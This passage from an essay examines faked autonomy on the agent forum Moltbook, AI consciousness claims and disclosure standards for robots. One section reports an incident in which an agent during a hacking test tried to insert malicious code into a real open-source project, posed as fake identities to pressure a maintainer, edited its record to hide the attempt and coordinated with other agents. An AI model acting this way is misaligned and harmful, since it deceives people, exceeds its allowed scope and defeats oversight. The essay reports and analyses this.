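Irregular posting can also come from software with nobody at the keyboard. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 busiest agents still active at the end of their 40-day study. By their own, slightly different cut-off, 99 were irregular, but all of them worked at machine speed. The busiest had taken 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. These figures include comments, which Li left out, so they don't directly contradict Li's results.

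Li had hoped to confirm the timing measure with two other signs of human influence: promotional or forced-sounding content, and the kind of X account that owned the agent. Both had almost no association with timing, at 0.04 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Li takes this to mean that the signals capture different aspects of human involvement. That may be true, but the two signs still don't support the timing measure, and Li had no posts of known origin to check it against.

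### The shutdown

Li therefore relies mainly on the shutdown. Moltbook went offline after the security breach. When it came back, every agent's access key had been reset, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, according to Li. Li argues that agents with attentive human operators came back first.

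Elsewhere in the same paper, the overall figure is 54.8%. The lower number may be left over from an earlier version that covered ten days. The difference is large either way, but the explanation also has problems. Li writes in one passage that human-operated agents returned first, and in another that agents running on heartbeats resumed before their human operators did because they needed no reconfiguration. The second claim is hard to reconcile with a reset that affected every agent.

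Li says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. The 44-hour figure would fit a shutdown that began a day later, on 1 February, a date that also appears in the paper.

The outage could also have distorted the scores. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for the fortnight, except during the outage, might have 63 gaps of 4 hours and one of 68. The mean gap would be 5 hours and the standard deviation about 7.9, giving a score of about 1.6. Even if the long gap were 44 hours, the score would be just over 1. Li describes removing gaps shorter than a second but doesn't mention removing the outage. If the outage stayed in the data, a perfectly regular agent that was active before and after it would count as human-influenced.

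This could also explain part of the 87.7%. Accounts that came back within six hours had the outage in their records, while many accounts in the overall figure joined later and had no record of it.

Li wrote the paper in under three weeks, with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that errors may remain. Its evidence of organised flooding is much stronger. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments that Li had collected up to 5 February, nearly all on that day. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which is hard to explain without a common script. Human prompting on Moltbook was probably also common, but the timing data can't show how common.

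### A society with very little conversation

In *Agents in the Wild*, a study for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) take the agents' social life more seriously. They analysed nine days of posts by 27,269 agents and describe governance, economies, tribal identities and organised religion emerging "spontaneously" within three to five days.

But they detected these institutions mainly by searching for keywords, which can't distinguish agents that govern from agents that only mention governance. Crustafarianism had a god called Lorb and five tenets, but its community had only 153 posts and 51 subscribers. The agents were also much friendlier than the headlines suggested, with 21 pro-human posts for every anti-human one. The top-scoring post, "NUCLEAR WAR", had 730,718 upvotes, many times the number of agents in the data. Another popular post included working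 code for exploiting a flaw in the voting system, so scores on the site are poor evidence of what the agents preferred.

Zhang and colleagues call the agents' social life an illusion. Only 4.1% of the pairs of agents that interacted did so in both directions. Almost 89% of comments replied directly to a post, and no exchange went more than four replies deep. The quarter of agents that used the most language about identity and consciousness interacted with 38% fewer partners than the next quarter.

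The team also noticed that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, and inferred that people were running most of the agents interactively. That is plausible, but OpenClaw runs on the owner's machine, so fully automatic agents will follow the same daily pattern if owners switch their computers off at night.

Zerhoudi and colleagues later found the same lack of conversation on a larger scale. Across 1.3 million posts, 91.4% of authors never returned to comment on their own posts. The researchers attribute this largely to the agents' instructions. The site's files included the advice to "be the friend who shows up", but what agents did depended on the checklist they ran at each heartbeat. Their behaviour changed at once when Moltbook changed a fixed rule or a step on the checklist, but they ignored general advice such as upvoting good posts. The shallow conversation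 and the posts about friendship on Moltbook are therefore both weak evidence of whether AI agents can sustain a relationship.

Owners can also give an agent written instructions to take initiative. One configuration file tested in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* included the line "You have FULL autonomy" and advice that engaging was better than staying silent. An agent that follows this file chooses its own topics, but its eagerness to engage comes from the instructions.

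Researchers disagreed about whether they could assume that all the content on Moltbook came from autonomous agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) states that there are "no human users in the interaction loop". *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) says its author could not verify that all the content came from autonomous agents, and *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) gives a similar warning. A paper that accepts the site's description without question can turn a marketing claim into a scientific finding about AI societies.

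*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that activity and popularity on Moltbook follow many of the patterns known from human forums, such as a few participants producing most of the posts. This resemblance doesn't settle whether the agents have minds. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* points out that many kinds of networks produce such patterns, whatever their members are like.

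### What the owners were doing

In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) questioned the agents' owners, which the earlier studies hadn't done. After analysing nearly five months of posts and comments, they interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. The owners' agents all ran on a regular schedule, so by Li's reasoning they would tend to look autonomous. Yet about two thirds of the surveyed owners said they changed their agent's set-up at least weekly, and about half had supplied material of their own.

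One owner gave his agent material on theology, an invented pseudo-religion and slug biology, and was then surprised by themes he had "never explicitly told it" about. Another talked with his agent at length about books and ideas, avoided giving it a narrow task, and waited to see "if something novel happens". Neither man describes dictating posts, but both influenced what their agents were likely to write about, and the models then wrote the posts.

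This is a more convincing picture of Moltbook than either a spontaneous society or a puppet show. It also fits one of the study's main findings, that most agents' output became more repetitive over the weeks, and those that stayed varied tended to have owners who valued novelty and supplied broad material. Lai and colleagues note that they can't say whether the owners caused the difference, or whether some of them wrote or edited posts. The sample was also small, all the interviewees were men, the survey covered only agents whose posts were unlike those of other agents, and the owners of spam networks presumably didn't volunteer.

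If an agent like the slug enthusiast's posted about an invented religion, the answer to "Did a human write this?" would be no, and many readers would conclude that the agent had thought of religion by itself.

### How many people think AI is conscious

Before Moltbook existed, many people thought AI systems might have experiences. In 2023, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans to rate how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences, and 67% gave it more than the lowest rating. More frequent users tended to give higher ratings. In a Sentience Institute survey the same year, about one in five American adults said some AI systems were already sentient.

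In 2024 Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked Americans and AI researchers how likely it was that AI with subjective experience already existed. The median answer was 5% among Americans and 1% among AI researchers. When asked about the chance that such AI would exist by 2034, the median answers were 30% and 25%.

These results differ largely because the surveys asked different questions. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that ChatGPT feels something would count among Colombatto and Fleming's 67% but would say no if asked whether AI is sentient today. The surveys also don't show that staged behaviour caused anyone's belief. Regular users may credit ChatGPT with experience because its conversation impresses them, or people who are inclined to see a mind in it may use it more. An experiment could test the effect of staging by showing all participants the same AI agent's post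 about consciousness and telling only some of them that the agent's owner had asked for it.

### The gaming problem

Even without hidden operators, Moltbook would present a difficulty that the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch called the gaming problem in 2023. Scientists look for behavioural signs that an animal feels pain. Hermit crabs, for example, are less likely to abandon a good shell than a poor one when they receive small electric shocks inside it, which suggests that they weigh the shock against the quality of the shell. This behaviour counts as evidence partly because crabs have not learned to imitate pain by reading about it.

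Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including novels, diaries, medical forums and philosophy papers about consciousness. Developers then train them further to give responses that people like. This training rewards models for reproducing the usual signs of feeling found in that writing. A model can therefore produce these signs whether or not it feels anything, and without intending to fool anyone.

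Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner had earlier proposed a test that would avoid this by keeping an AI away from all human talk of consciousness and seeing whether it comes up with the idea by itself. The test would be informative but is hardly practical for a language model, which needs human text to learn language. Moltbook was far from those conditions, since its agents had learned from human text, read each other's posts about consciousness and followed instructions that suggested the topic.

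The gaming problem doesn't show that language models have no experiences. People also learn to talk about pain from other people, and their pain is still real. But each of us has other reasons to believe that people feel pain, such as our similar bodies and shared evolutionary history, and these don't apply to language models. Birch suggests looking for deeper signs in how a system processes information, which are harder to pick up by imitation. Researchers disagree about which signs those would be.

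Two questions therefore come before any conclusion about a mind. The first is whether the system produced the behaviour itself. Robovie did not when it protested being put in the closet, because a person was speaking through it. If the system did produce the behaviour, someone still has to show that it is more than a reproduction of what people write. Most of the argument about Moltbook concerned only the first question. Even if a perfect record showed that no person had influenced an agent, its declaration that it is conscious would be poor evidence of consciousness.

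### Schwitzgebel, Suleyman and the case against forced denials

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2023 that AI systems should not confuse people about their sentience or moral status. In his view, designers should, as far as possible, avoid building systems whose status is unclear and give each system an appearance that invites the emotional reaction it deserves. Under this rule, a program that feels nothing shouldn't beg for its life, and a system that could suffer shouldn't be made to look like a mere tool.

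Scripted pleas and staged impulses in a simple machine clearly break the rule that a system should prompt the reactions it deserves. The rule is harder to apply to advanced language models, because the designer has to know what reaction a system deserves, which is disputed.

In August 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, warned that companies could build "seemingly conscious AI" within two or three years using existing methods. The ingredients he listed include fluent language, an empathetic personality, memory, claims of subjective experience, goals and autonomy. He saw no evidence that current systems were conscious, but he worried that many people would believe AI was conscious and campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. He wanted companies to build AI that always presents itself as AI and avoids signs of consciousness.

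Moltbook partly supports Suleyman. Agents with a timer, a personality file and a public forum convinced some observers for a few days, without any new technology. Suleyman has an interest in the matter, because AI systems with rights would be awkward for a company that sells them. But companies also profit from companions that seem to care about their users, so commercial interests don't all favour one side.

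His advice becomes more questionable if it means training a model to deny all experience. Given the gaming problem, a trained "I have no feelings" is no better evidence than a trained "I am afraid". If a future system did have experiences, such training would remove one possible way to find out, and users would meanwhile hear an answer that nobody can justify. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues recommended in 2024 that AI companies acknowledge the moral status of AI as a serious open question and ensure that their models do the same. OpenAI took a similar position in its published guidelines for its models in 2025, although it admitted that ChatGPT often just answered no.

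The worry about prejudging whether a machine has a mind is reasonable for large language models but much less so for simple devices. When a doll plays a recorded line about having waited all day, its maker can safely say that it did not wait. For a large model, "it's an open question" is more honest than claiming or denying a mind, but a lonely user may hear that answer as a hesitant yes.

None of this uncertainty prevents whoever runs an agent from saying whether a timer or a request prompted a post.

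### Dismissing behaviour that was real

Exposed fakes can also lead people to dismiss real behaviour by AI agents. Someone who has learned that people staged the most alarming posts on Moltbook may assume that the next alarming story about agents is staged too. Legal scholars have described a similar effect of fake videos, called the liar's dividend, in which politicians dismiss genuine evidence as fake. In experiments by Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, this tactic won politicians some support when the scandal was reported in text, but not when there was video. It is unknown whether Moltbook has had this effect, but reports about agents are usually text, the format in which the tactic won support.

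A real case came six months later, in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

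In this incident an AI agent posed as several people, the reverse of Moltbook, where people had posed as AI agents. The incident also included some of the coordination between agents that had excited Moltbook's audience. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them.

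People set the agent's task. They had also deliberately switched on internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms. But nobody told the agent to deceive anyone or chose its fake identities. AISI could have stopped the agent but had no monitoring designed to watch the test live, and discovered the activity through a general security alert. The agent was therefore highly autonomous in how it pursued the goal, but people had given it that goal.

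This incident can also be exaggerated. AISI found unsanctioned actions in only 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of the 19 actions came from Mythos 5. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as having no permitted solution, although it sometimes behaved the same way when it had everything it needed. Nothing about the incident suggests that the model felt anything. Deceiving a maintainer takes planning and some ability to predict how people will respond, and a system could have both without being conscious.

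The strongest reason for discounting the behaviour is that the model may have thought it was all a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by recreating the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the test, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

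AISI could establish who did what because it had transcripts of all 122 runs, searched them automatically and had experts read them. Most people who argued about Moltbook had only the finished posts and their timestamps.

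## What a disclosure norm should specify

A nursing home that wants to be open about its robot can already consult several published principles and standards. Most would have the home tell residents that the robot is a machine, which residents can already see, but few would help them find out who sent the robot or who is choosing its words.

### The robotics principle of 2010

In September 2010, two British research councils brought together people from robotics, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences, who drafted five rules for those who design, sell and use robots. The rules went online in 2011, and *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) reprinted them with minor corrections. According to *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (Bryson, 2016), the idea that nobody should deceive users about a robot's capacities came from the participants, not the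 government, and the participants knew it would anger some of their colleagues.

That idea became the fourth rule, which has two versions. Under the semi-legal version, designers should not exploit vulnerable users through deceptive design, and robots' "machine nature should be transparent". The version for the general public omits transparency and only forbids using "the illusion of emotions and intent" to exploit vulnerable users.

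The drafters accepted that a robot may sometimes seem intelligent, and they thought robot pets could comfort people. They worried that a manufacturer might invent needs for a robot and charge an owner who had grown attached to it for meeting them. Their remedy was to let anyone who owns or meets a robot "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, perhaps by scanning a bar code or looking the robot up in a register. The fifth rule would also let people find out who is legally responsible for the robot, much as a vehicle register identifies a car's keeper.

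In the 1939 film, however, the curtain hides a man. The drafters wanted to remind users that a robot's intelligence is artificial, but that reminder would mislead someone talking to a hidden operator. A register entry could state that remote operation is possible, but not whether anyone is operating the robot at a given moment.

Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) call the fourth rule a step in the right direction but say it needs more detail. Van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2021), in *The Need for Ethical Principles and Guidelines in Social Robots*, object that it doesn't define deception or who counts as vulnerable. They propose that designers treat every user as vulnerable, and that robots give no personal opinions and avoid "I" except when giving information, as in "I will bring you a glass of water". This would rule out "I felt like visiting" but allow "I will come back at four", even if an operator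 will decide whether the robot returns.

### BS 8611 and a teddy bear with two modes

The British standard BS 8611 gives designers a method for finding and reducing a robot's ethical risks. Winfield, in *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI*, describes the 2016 edition as guidance, not a code of practice. That edition incorporates the 2010 principles and lists 20 hazards, including deception. It doesn't address "non-embodied autonomous systems", according to *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots*, so it offers little for an AI agent without a body. BSI withdrew it on 27 March 2023, according to the catalogue entry for *Robots and robotic devices* (2016). The current edition, BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023), has revised sections to help users identify ethical risks.

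Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, try the method on an imaginary robot teddy bear that chats, sings and tells stories. In its "child minder" mode, parents can watch, listen and speak through the bear from elsewhere. A child may tell the bear a secret while her parents are listening. When nobody is listening, she may tell it something she hopes they will hear.

Winfield and Winkle rate this risk as high. They propose signalling when the parents connect and having them speak in their own voices, so that the bear's synthetic voice always means it is running by itself. This is probably the best idea in these proposals, because the child doesn't have to read or remember a notice. They also recommend removing the child-minder mode, because parents might rely on it too much.

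They also want the bear to avoid phrases such as "I like you", which suggest feelings. But to stop children playing obsessively, they suggest exploring a function in which the bear "needs to sleep now". That would be scripted spontaneity, introduced to reduce a different risk. The bear could end the game honestly by saying "Your parents set a half-hour limit, and it's up", though that would be less charming.

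### The IEEE standards

The engineering association IEEE published its transparency standard, IEEE 7001-2021, in March 2022 and lists it as active, with no revision under way (IEEE, 2022). *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains the draft standard, which defines transparency as giving an audience honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form that suits them. By that definition, a resident should learn that an operator typed what the robot said, because the operator caused the robot to say it.

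The detailed requirements are less helpful to her. The draft sets levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. For users, a manual meets level 1 and an interactive simulation meets level 2. At level 3 the robot can explain its last action when asked, and at level 4 it can say what it would do in other situations. For the public, level 1 requires a system to identify itself as autonomous, which would be misleading if a person were speaking through it.

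A product complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot with a good manual could comply while bystanders learned nothing. Winfield and colleagues themselves warn that a claim of compliance alone would be misleading. Researchers have gone beyond this minimum when applying the standard. In the experiment reported in *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots*, the robot gave fuller spoken information, supported by gestures and by signs in the room.

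The most useful requirement for exposing faked autonomy is a data log intended for accident investigators. At level 2 of this requirement, the robot keeps a time-stamped record of what its sensors detected, what commands users gave and how its motors moved. Level 3 adds the robot's high-level decisions, and level 4 adds the reasons for them. If an operator's instructions count as user commands, the log would show whether someone directed the robot during a visit.

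A newer standard, IEEE 3152-2024, is meant to identify whether a machine, a human or a combination of the two is behind a communication, including a robotic one (IEEE, 2024). It defines visual, textual and auditory marks for this purpose, but no methods for detecting machines (IEEE, 2025). Watson (2025), in *IEEE 3152*, lists five categories: a human, an autonomous AI, a hybrid under human oversight, a human whose actions AI steers, and media that AI has significantly altered. One suggested use is to show whether a human is actively controlling a telepresence robot in healthcare.

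That would tell the resident much more than "this is a robot". But "hybrid under human oversight" seems to cover both a supervisor who never intervenes and one who types every other sentence. The categories, as Watson describes them, also don't distinguish a remark that a model initiated from one that a timer triggered.

These standards are voluntary, but Winfield points out that licensing authorities can insist on a standard and governments can require it in purchasing contracts. A public hospital could therefore demand an activity log and clear marks from its robot supplier without waiting for a new law.

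### Four levels of anthropomorphic deception

Babel and colleagues classify systems by three claims they can make about themselves, each building on the one before. A system can claim humanlikeness through its appearance, movement or speech. It claims agency when it presents itself as acting independently towards goals, and selfhood when it also presents itself as having emotions, desires or a lasting identity.

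| Level | What the system claims | Example uses | When it might be acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: none | No humanlikeness or agency | Cleaning, delivery and search-and-rescue robots that don't speak | The system makes no humanlike claims that need justifying |
| 1: transparent | Humanlikeness, while reminding people that it is a machine | Information assistants and service robots ("Remember, I am just a robot") | As the standard for most applications |
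| 2: implicit | Humanlikeness and agency, without correcting people who infer more | Exercise coaches and children's learning tools ("I learn so much when you read to me!") | With a strong reason, such as better learning or health |
| 3: explicit | Selfhood as well | Suicide intervention, or persuading a patient to continue chemotherapy ("I'll be very upset if you don't") | Only when absolutely necessary, in life-or-death situations |

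Babel and colleagues want explicit consent from the user or a guardian at every level, given in a dialogue with the machine instead of through a clause in a user agreement. The dialogue would cover who is involved, what the system is meant to achieve, which methods it may use and what could go wrong, with example scenarios to make sure the person understands. Level 3 would need especially strict consent in advance.

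This is reasonable for a companion that someone will use for months. It seems unworkable at level 0, which includes delivery robots on public streets, because nobody can hold a consent dialogue with every pedestrian.

Designers have an incentive to move up the levels. In one experiment that Babel and colleagues discuss, a Nao robot tried to influence people's guesses about the number of jelly beans in a jar. The robot was significantly more persuasive when it said "it would make me happy" if they used its guess than when it cited its computer vision. Babel and colleagues classify the emotional appeal as close to level 3.

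The framework therefore helps designers notice wording they might otherwise treat as decoration. It is less useful for faked autonomy because its classifications don't depend on who produced the wording. In another of its examples, a Pepper robot running an experiment told participants, "I will reward you for your performance". Babel and colleagues put this at level 2 because of the first-person language, regardless of the hidden person operating Pepper.

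### When "I have no goals" is misleading

Babel and colleagues treat claims of agency and selfhood as deceptive because they think machines can't currently have intentions or emotions. They also say they are agnostic about AI sentience, which is hard to reconcile with ruling out machine emotions.

Intentions are a separate matter, since a system might have them in a functional sense without feeling anything. Babel and colleagues define agency as acting independently towards a goal under internal control, and they accept that this doesn't require consciousness. Some AI agents now meet that definition to a considerable degree. An agent that spends a day repairing software sets intermediate goals, changes its approach when a test fails and stops when the tests pass. If it announces "I'm going to rewrite the login code first" and then does so, it has accurately told its user what it was going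 to do.

The final goal often belongs to the user, but an agent may still intend the individual steps, as an employee does when carrying out a manager's plan. In AISI's hacking test, for example, the agent invented fake identities without being told to.

A better objection is that this account implies that even a thermostat intends to keep a room at 20 degrees. But a thermostat follows one simple rule, and anyone who knows the rule gains nothing by talking about the thermostat's goals. With a capable agent, knowing the goal helps people predict how it will get around an obstacle nobody foresaw. The difference is one of degree, and a doll that plays a line when a sensor detects movement is much closer to the thermostat.

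A claim of agency can be true, false or partly true. "I'll look for another way round" is true if the robot plans its own route, but false if a person is steering it. Babel and colleagues' levels measure how much agency a system claims, and they would measure deception only if all the claims were false.

Disclaimers can also mislead. If a phone company instructs an AI agent to stop customers from cancelling, and the agent says "I'm only an AI, I have no goals", a customer may take its advice as neutral. "The company has set me up to persuade you to stay" would be more honest and give the customer a reason to be careful. "I'm just a robot" is equally misleading when an operator is listening.

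Reminders can also be too easy to add. Babel and colleagues suggest that a vacuum cleaner programmed to say "I love to vacuum!" could return to level 1 by adding that it was only kidding and can't really love things. A company could attach that disclaimer to almost any emotional appeal.

### The parts of a workable norm

A disclosure norm has to assign the duty to people who know the facts. The manufacturer knows whether a robot can have a remote operator and can build in a signal that comes on automatically when one connects. The care home knows who scheduled the visit. The duty should fall on the publishing company for a demonstration video and on the account owner for an AI agent's post. People who repost the material can't check the facts, but they should leave the label in place.

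The disclosure should state who or what started the behaviour and who chose its content. It should also mention if a person can see or hear the audience. For recordings, it should include how many attempts the company made and whether it cut or sped up the footage. For text, it should include the request behind it, any human editing and whether someone selected it from several outputs. The philosopher Christian Tarsney has proposed something similar for AI systems, which Babel and colleagues summarise as disclosing model versions, prompts and unedited outputs. Nobody needs to list everyone who helped to train the model. A fact should be disclosed if knowing it would change what a reasonable audience thinks the machine did by itself, or what they would say in front of it.

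People need this information before they rely on the behaviour, again when control changes in a way that matters to them, and whenever they ask. A single notice in the lobby would miss a visitor who arrives by another door. Recordings need labels that stay attached when they are shared. When the servers for the social robot Jibo were about to close, it told its owners in a farewell message that its time with them had been a pleasure. Van Maris and colleagues point out that the owners knew the developers were saying goodbye. But recordings spread on social media to people who didn't know this and could think the robot understood what was happening.

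A record should back up the disclosure, so that someone can check it. For one visit by a care robot, it might look like this:

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Visit to room 12 begins | Schedule entered by a nurse |
| 14:02 | Robot greets the resident | Language model |
| 14:06 | Camera and microphone feed opens | Operator |
| 14:07 | Robot asks about her knee | Sentence typed by the operator |
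| 14:09 | Feed closes | Operator |

Detailed logs can threaten privacy, as Winfield and colleagues recognise. The RoboTed assessment proposes storing only the last few hours of data, inside the toy. That protects the child but wouldn't help a family that complains a week later. A log like the one above doesn't need audio, video or transcripts, so a care home could keep it for several months with little risk to the resident's privacy. The resident, her representative and an inspector should all be able to see it.

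### Four sample labels

Token Runner suggests that every robot video should answer one question, which is who is holding the controller. A label for a demonstration video could answer it like this:

> The robot balanced and walked by itself. A person in another room moved its arms and spoke its words. This video shows the best of 12 attempts, at normal speed and without cuts.

The label should appear on screen while the robot is acting and in the text of the post. A label such as "Best of 12" also needs a rule for counting failures, such as Figure's rule that an attempt fails if a person has to step in for safety.

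A care robot could speak its label as part of an ordinary greeting:

> Hello, Mrs Ward. The nurses asked me to visit. A computer is choosing my words, and nobody is listening in.

If someone takes over, that person should speak in their own voice:

> This is Tom from the support team. I'm speaking through the robot now, and I can see and hear you.

The robot should give the first greeting only when every part of it is true. If the robot stores recordings that staff can play later, "nobody is listening in" would be too reassuring.

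A companion app can put its label directly above an unprompted message:

> This is an automatic check-in after two days away. AI wrote it using your last chat. You can turn these off.
>
> How did the interview go?

The user still gets a considerate question. The app just doesn't claim to have been thinking about her.

For an AI agent's public post, the label should describe the owner's part in it:

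> An AI agent run by Maria Rossi wrote this post. She asked for a post about consciousness and chose this one from five drafts. The request and all five drafts are linked below.

If nobody asked for an agent's post, the label could read "Written during a scheduled run. Nobody requested this topic" and link to the agent's standing instructions. Readers could then see whether those instructions encouraged the agent to write about its inner life.

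### Objections to labels

Some therapists may fear that labels would make a robot less effective. Winkle, Caleb-Solly and colleagues conclude in *Assessing and addressing ethical risk from anthropomorphism and deception* that humanlike features matter to how well an assistive robot works and carry relatively low ethical risk. Babel and colleagues also doubt that a tutor or companion can stay effective if it keeps denying its agency.

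A robot can keep its face, voice and jokes even when its user knows who is operating it. Children in Amsterdam liked a robot as much when they knew about its operator. Staff can explain the arrangement before a session so they don't have to interrupt the play. If a therapy works only when the patient is wrong about who is speaking, its providers should have to show that it works and that no honest version would work.

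Many people will probably stop reading the notices if the same sentence appears every day, so designers should interrupt users only for changes that matter, such as a person starting to listen. They could signal these changes with a different voice, which is harder to overlook than a line of text.

When software steadies an arm that a person is guiding, control can shift between them many times a minute, which is too often to announce each shift. The label can instead describe control of movement, speech and the decision to visit separately, and the log can record the finer detail. If an operator keeps connecting and disconnecting, the robot should show throughout the visit that a person is present.

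Companies will also look for wording that is accurate but uninformative. "A person may assist at any time" would be true of nearly every product, so it wouldn't help people understand the one in front of them. "Autonomous by default" leaves out how often the default applies. A norm can limit this by fixing a few standard phrases and requiring numbers where a company claims a success rate. Companies could still lie, so inspectors also need access to the logs, and the penalty for a false label has to exceed what the company gains from it.

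### Consent in advance

Some people might agree in advance to be deceived. A new resident could tell the home that she doesn't mind if the robot pretends to have missed her, and that she'd rather not be reminded each time that it's pretending. Respecting that choice seems better than forcing reminders on her.

Such consent should cover a specific pretence rather than "social features" in general. It should expire unless she renews it, and she should be able to withdraw it without losing other care. But someone who has forgotten about the pretence doesn't know there is anything to withdraw, so a relative or advocate could review the arrangement with her every few months. Her consent can't cover her visitors, who haven't agreed to anything.

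An advance agreement is much less suitable when the listener is hidden. Someone who agrees in January that staff may sometimes listen through the robot won't know in June when they are listening, so she can't decide what to keep from them.

Informed consent is difficult with social robots even when nobody hides anything. Berzuk and colleagues point out that a person has to understand the information and be free to act on it. They mention patients who agree to a "tissue removal" without realising they will lose a whole organ. A resident might likewise agree to "remote assistance" without realising that a stranger may see her bedroom.

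Contract law doesn't help much either. Berzuk and colleagues, writing mainly about Canadian law, explain that courts strongly presume that people who meet face to face know whom they are dealing with. A resident talking to a remotely operated robot is face to face with the machine but not with its operator. Many contracts also require people to accept all the terms or go without, and the parents of an autistic child who seems to benefit from a robot may feel that they can't refuse.

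People who know they may leave can still find it hard to do so. In an experiment that Berzuk and colleagues cite, people doing a dull task knew they could stop at any time, but a robot urged them to continue whenever they tried to stop. Nearly half obeyed. Some did so because they thought the robot couldn't respond to anything unexpected, so understanding that it was a machine didn't remove the pressure to continue.

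### Where the design has to change

Berzuk and colleagues compare companies that make social robots with bars. A bar profits from selling alcohol, which weakens the judgement customers need to protect themselves, so courts expect the bar to look after its customers and not just leave the choice to them. Similarly, a company that designs a robot to win people's trust can't rely entirely on warning them to be careful with it.

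A notice can work when people can understand it, remember it for as long as it matters and act on it. A viewer can learn from it that a person moved the robot's arms, and a reader can learn that an owner requested a post. A visitor who learns that someone is listening can change the subject. If people cannot do all three, the designer has to change what the system does.

Operators shouldn't be able to open a camera feed silently in a bedroom or bathroom, whatever the resident signed on arrival. An indicator that the operator can't switch off would help residents who understand it. For those who don't, the home should disable the feed except in emergencies. Companies also shouldn't script a robot to act as if it needs a paid upgrade or suffers without one, which is close to what the drafters of the 2010 rule feared.

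Simulated pleas to people with dementia need a similar limit. Suppose a robot says "Please don't leave me alone" whenever a resident gets up to go to lunch. A nurse can explain that the robot isn't lonely, but the resident may have forgotten by the next day, and the plea will work again. The robot shouldn't try to influence what the resident does by claiming to be afraid, lonely or in need. It could still greet her warmly or purr when she strokes it.

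The hardest case is a resident who refuses essential medicine but might take it if the robot claimed that her refusal upset it. Babel and colleagues would consider such a claim only with strict prior consent, which someone with advanced dementia can't give. The robot can say that it is time for her tablets and, if true, that her daughter asked it to remind her. If she still refuses, it should call a nurse.
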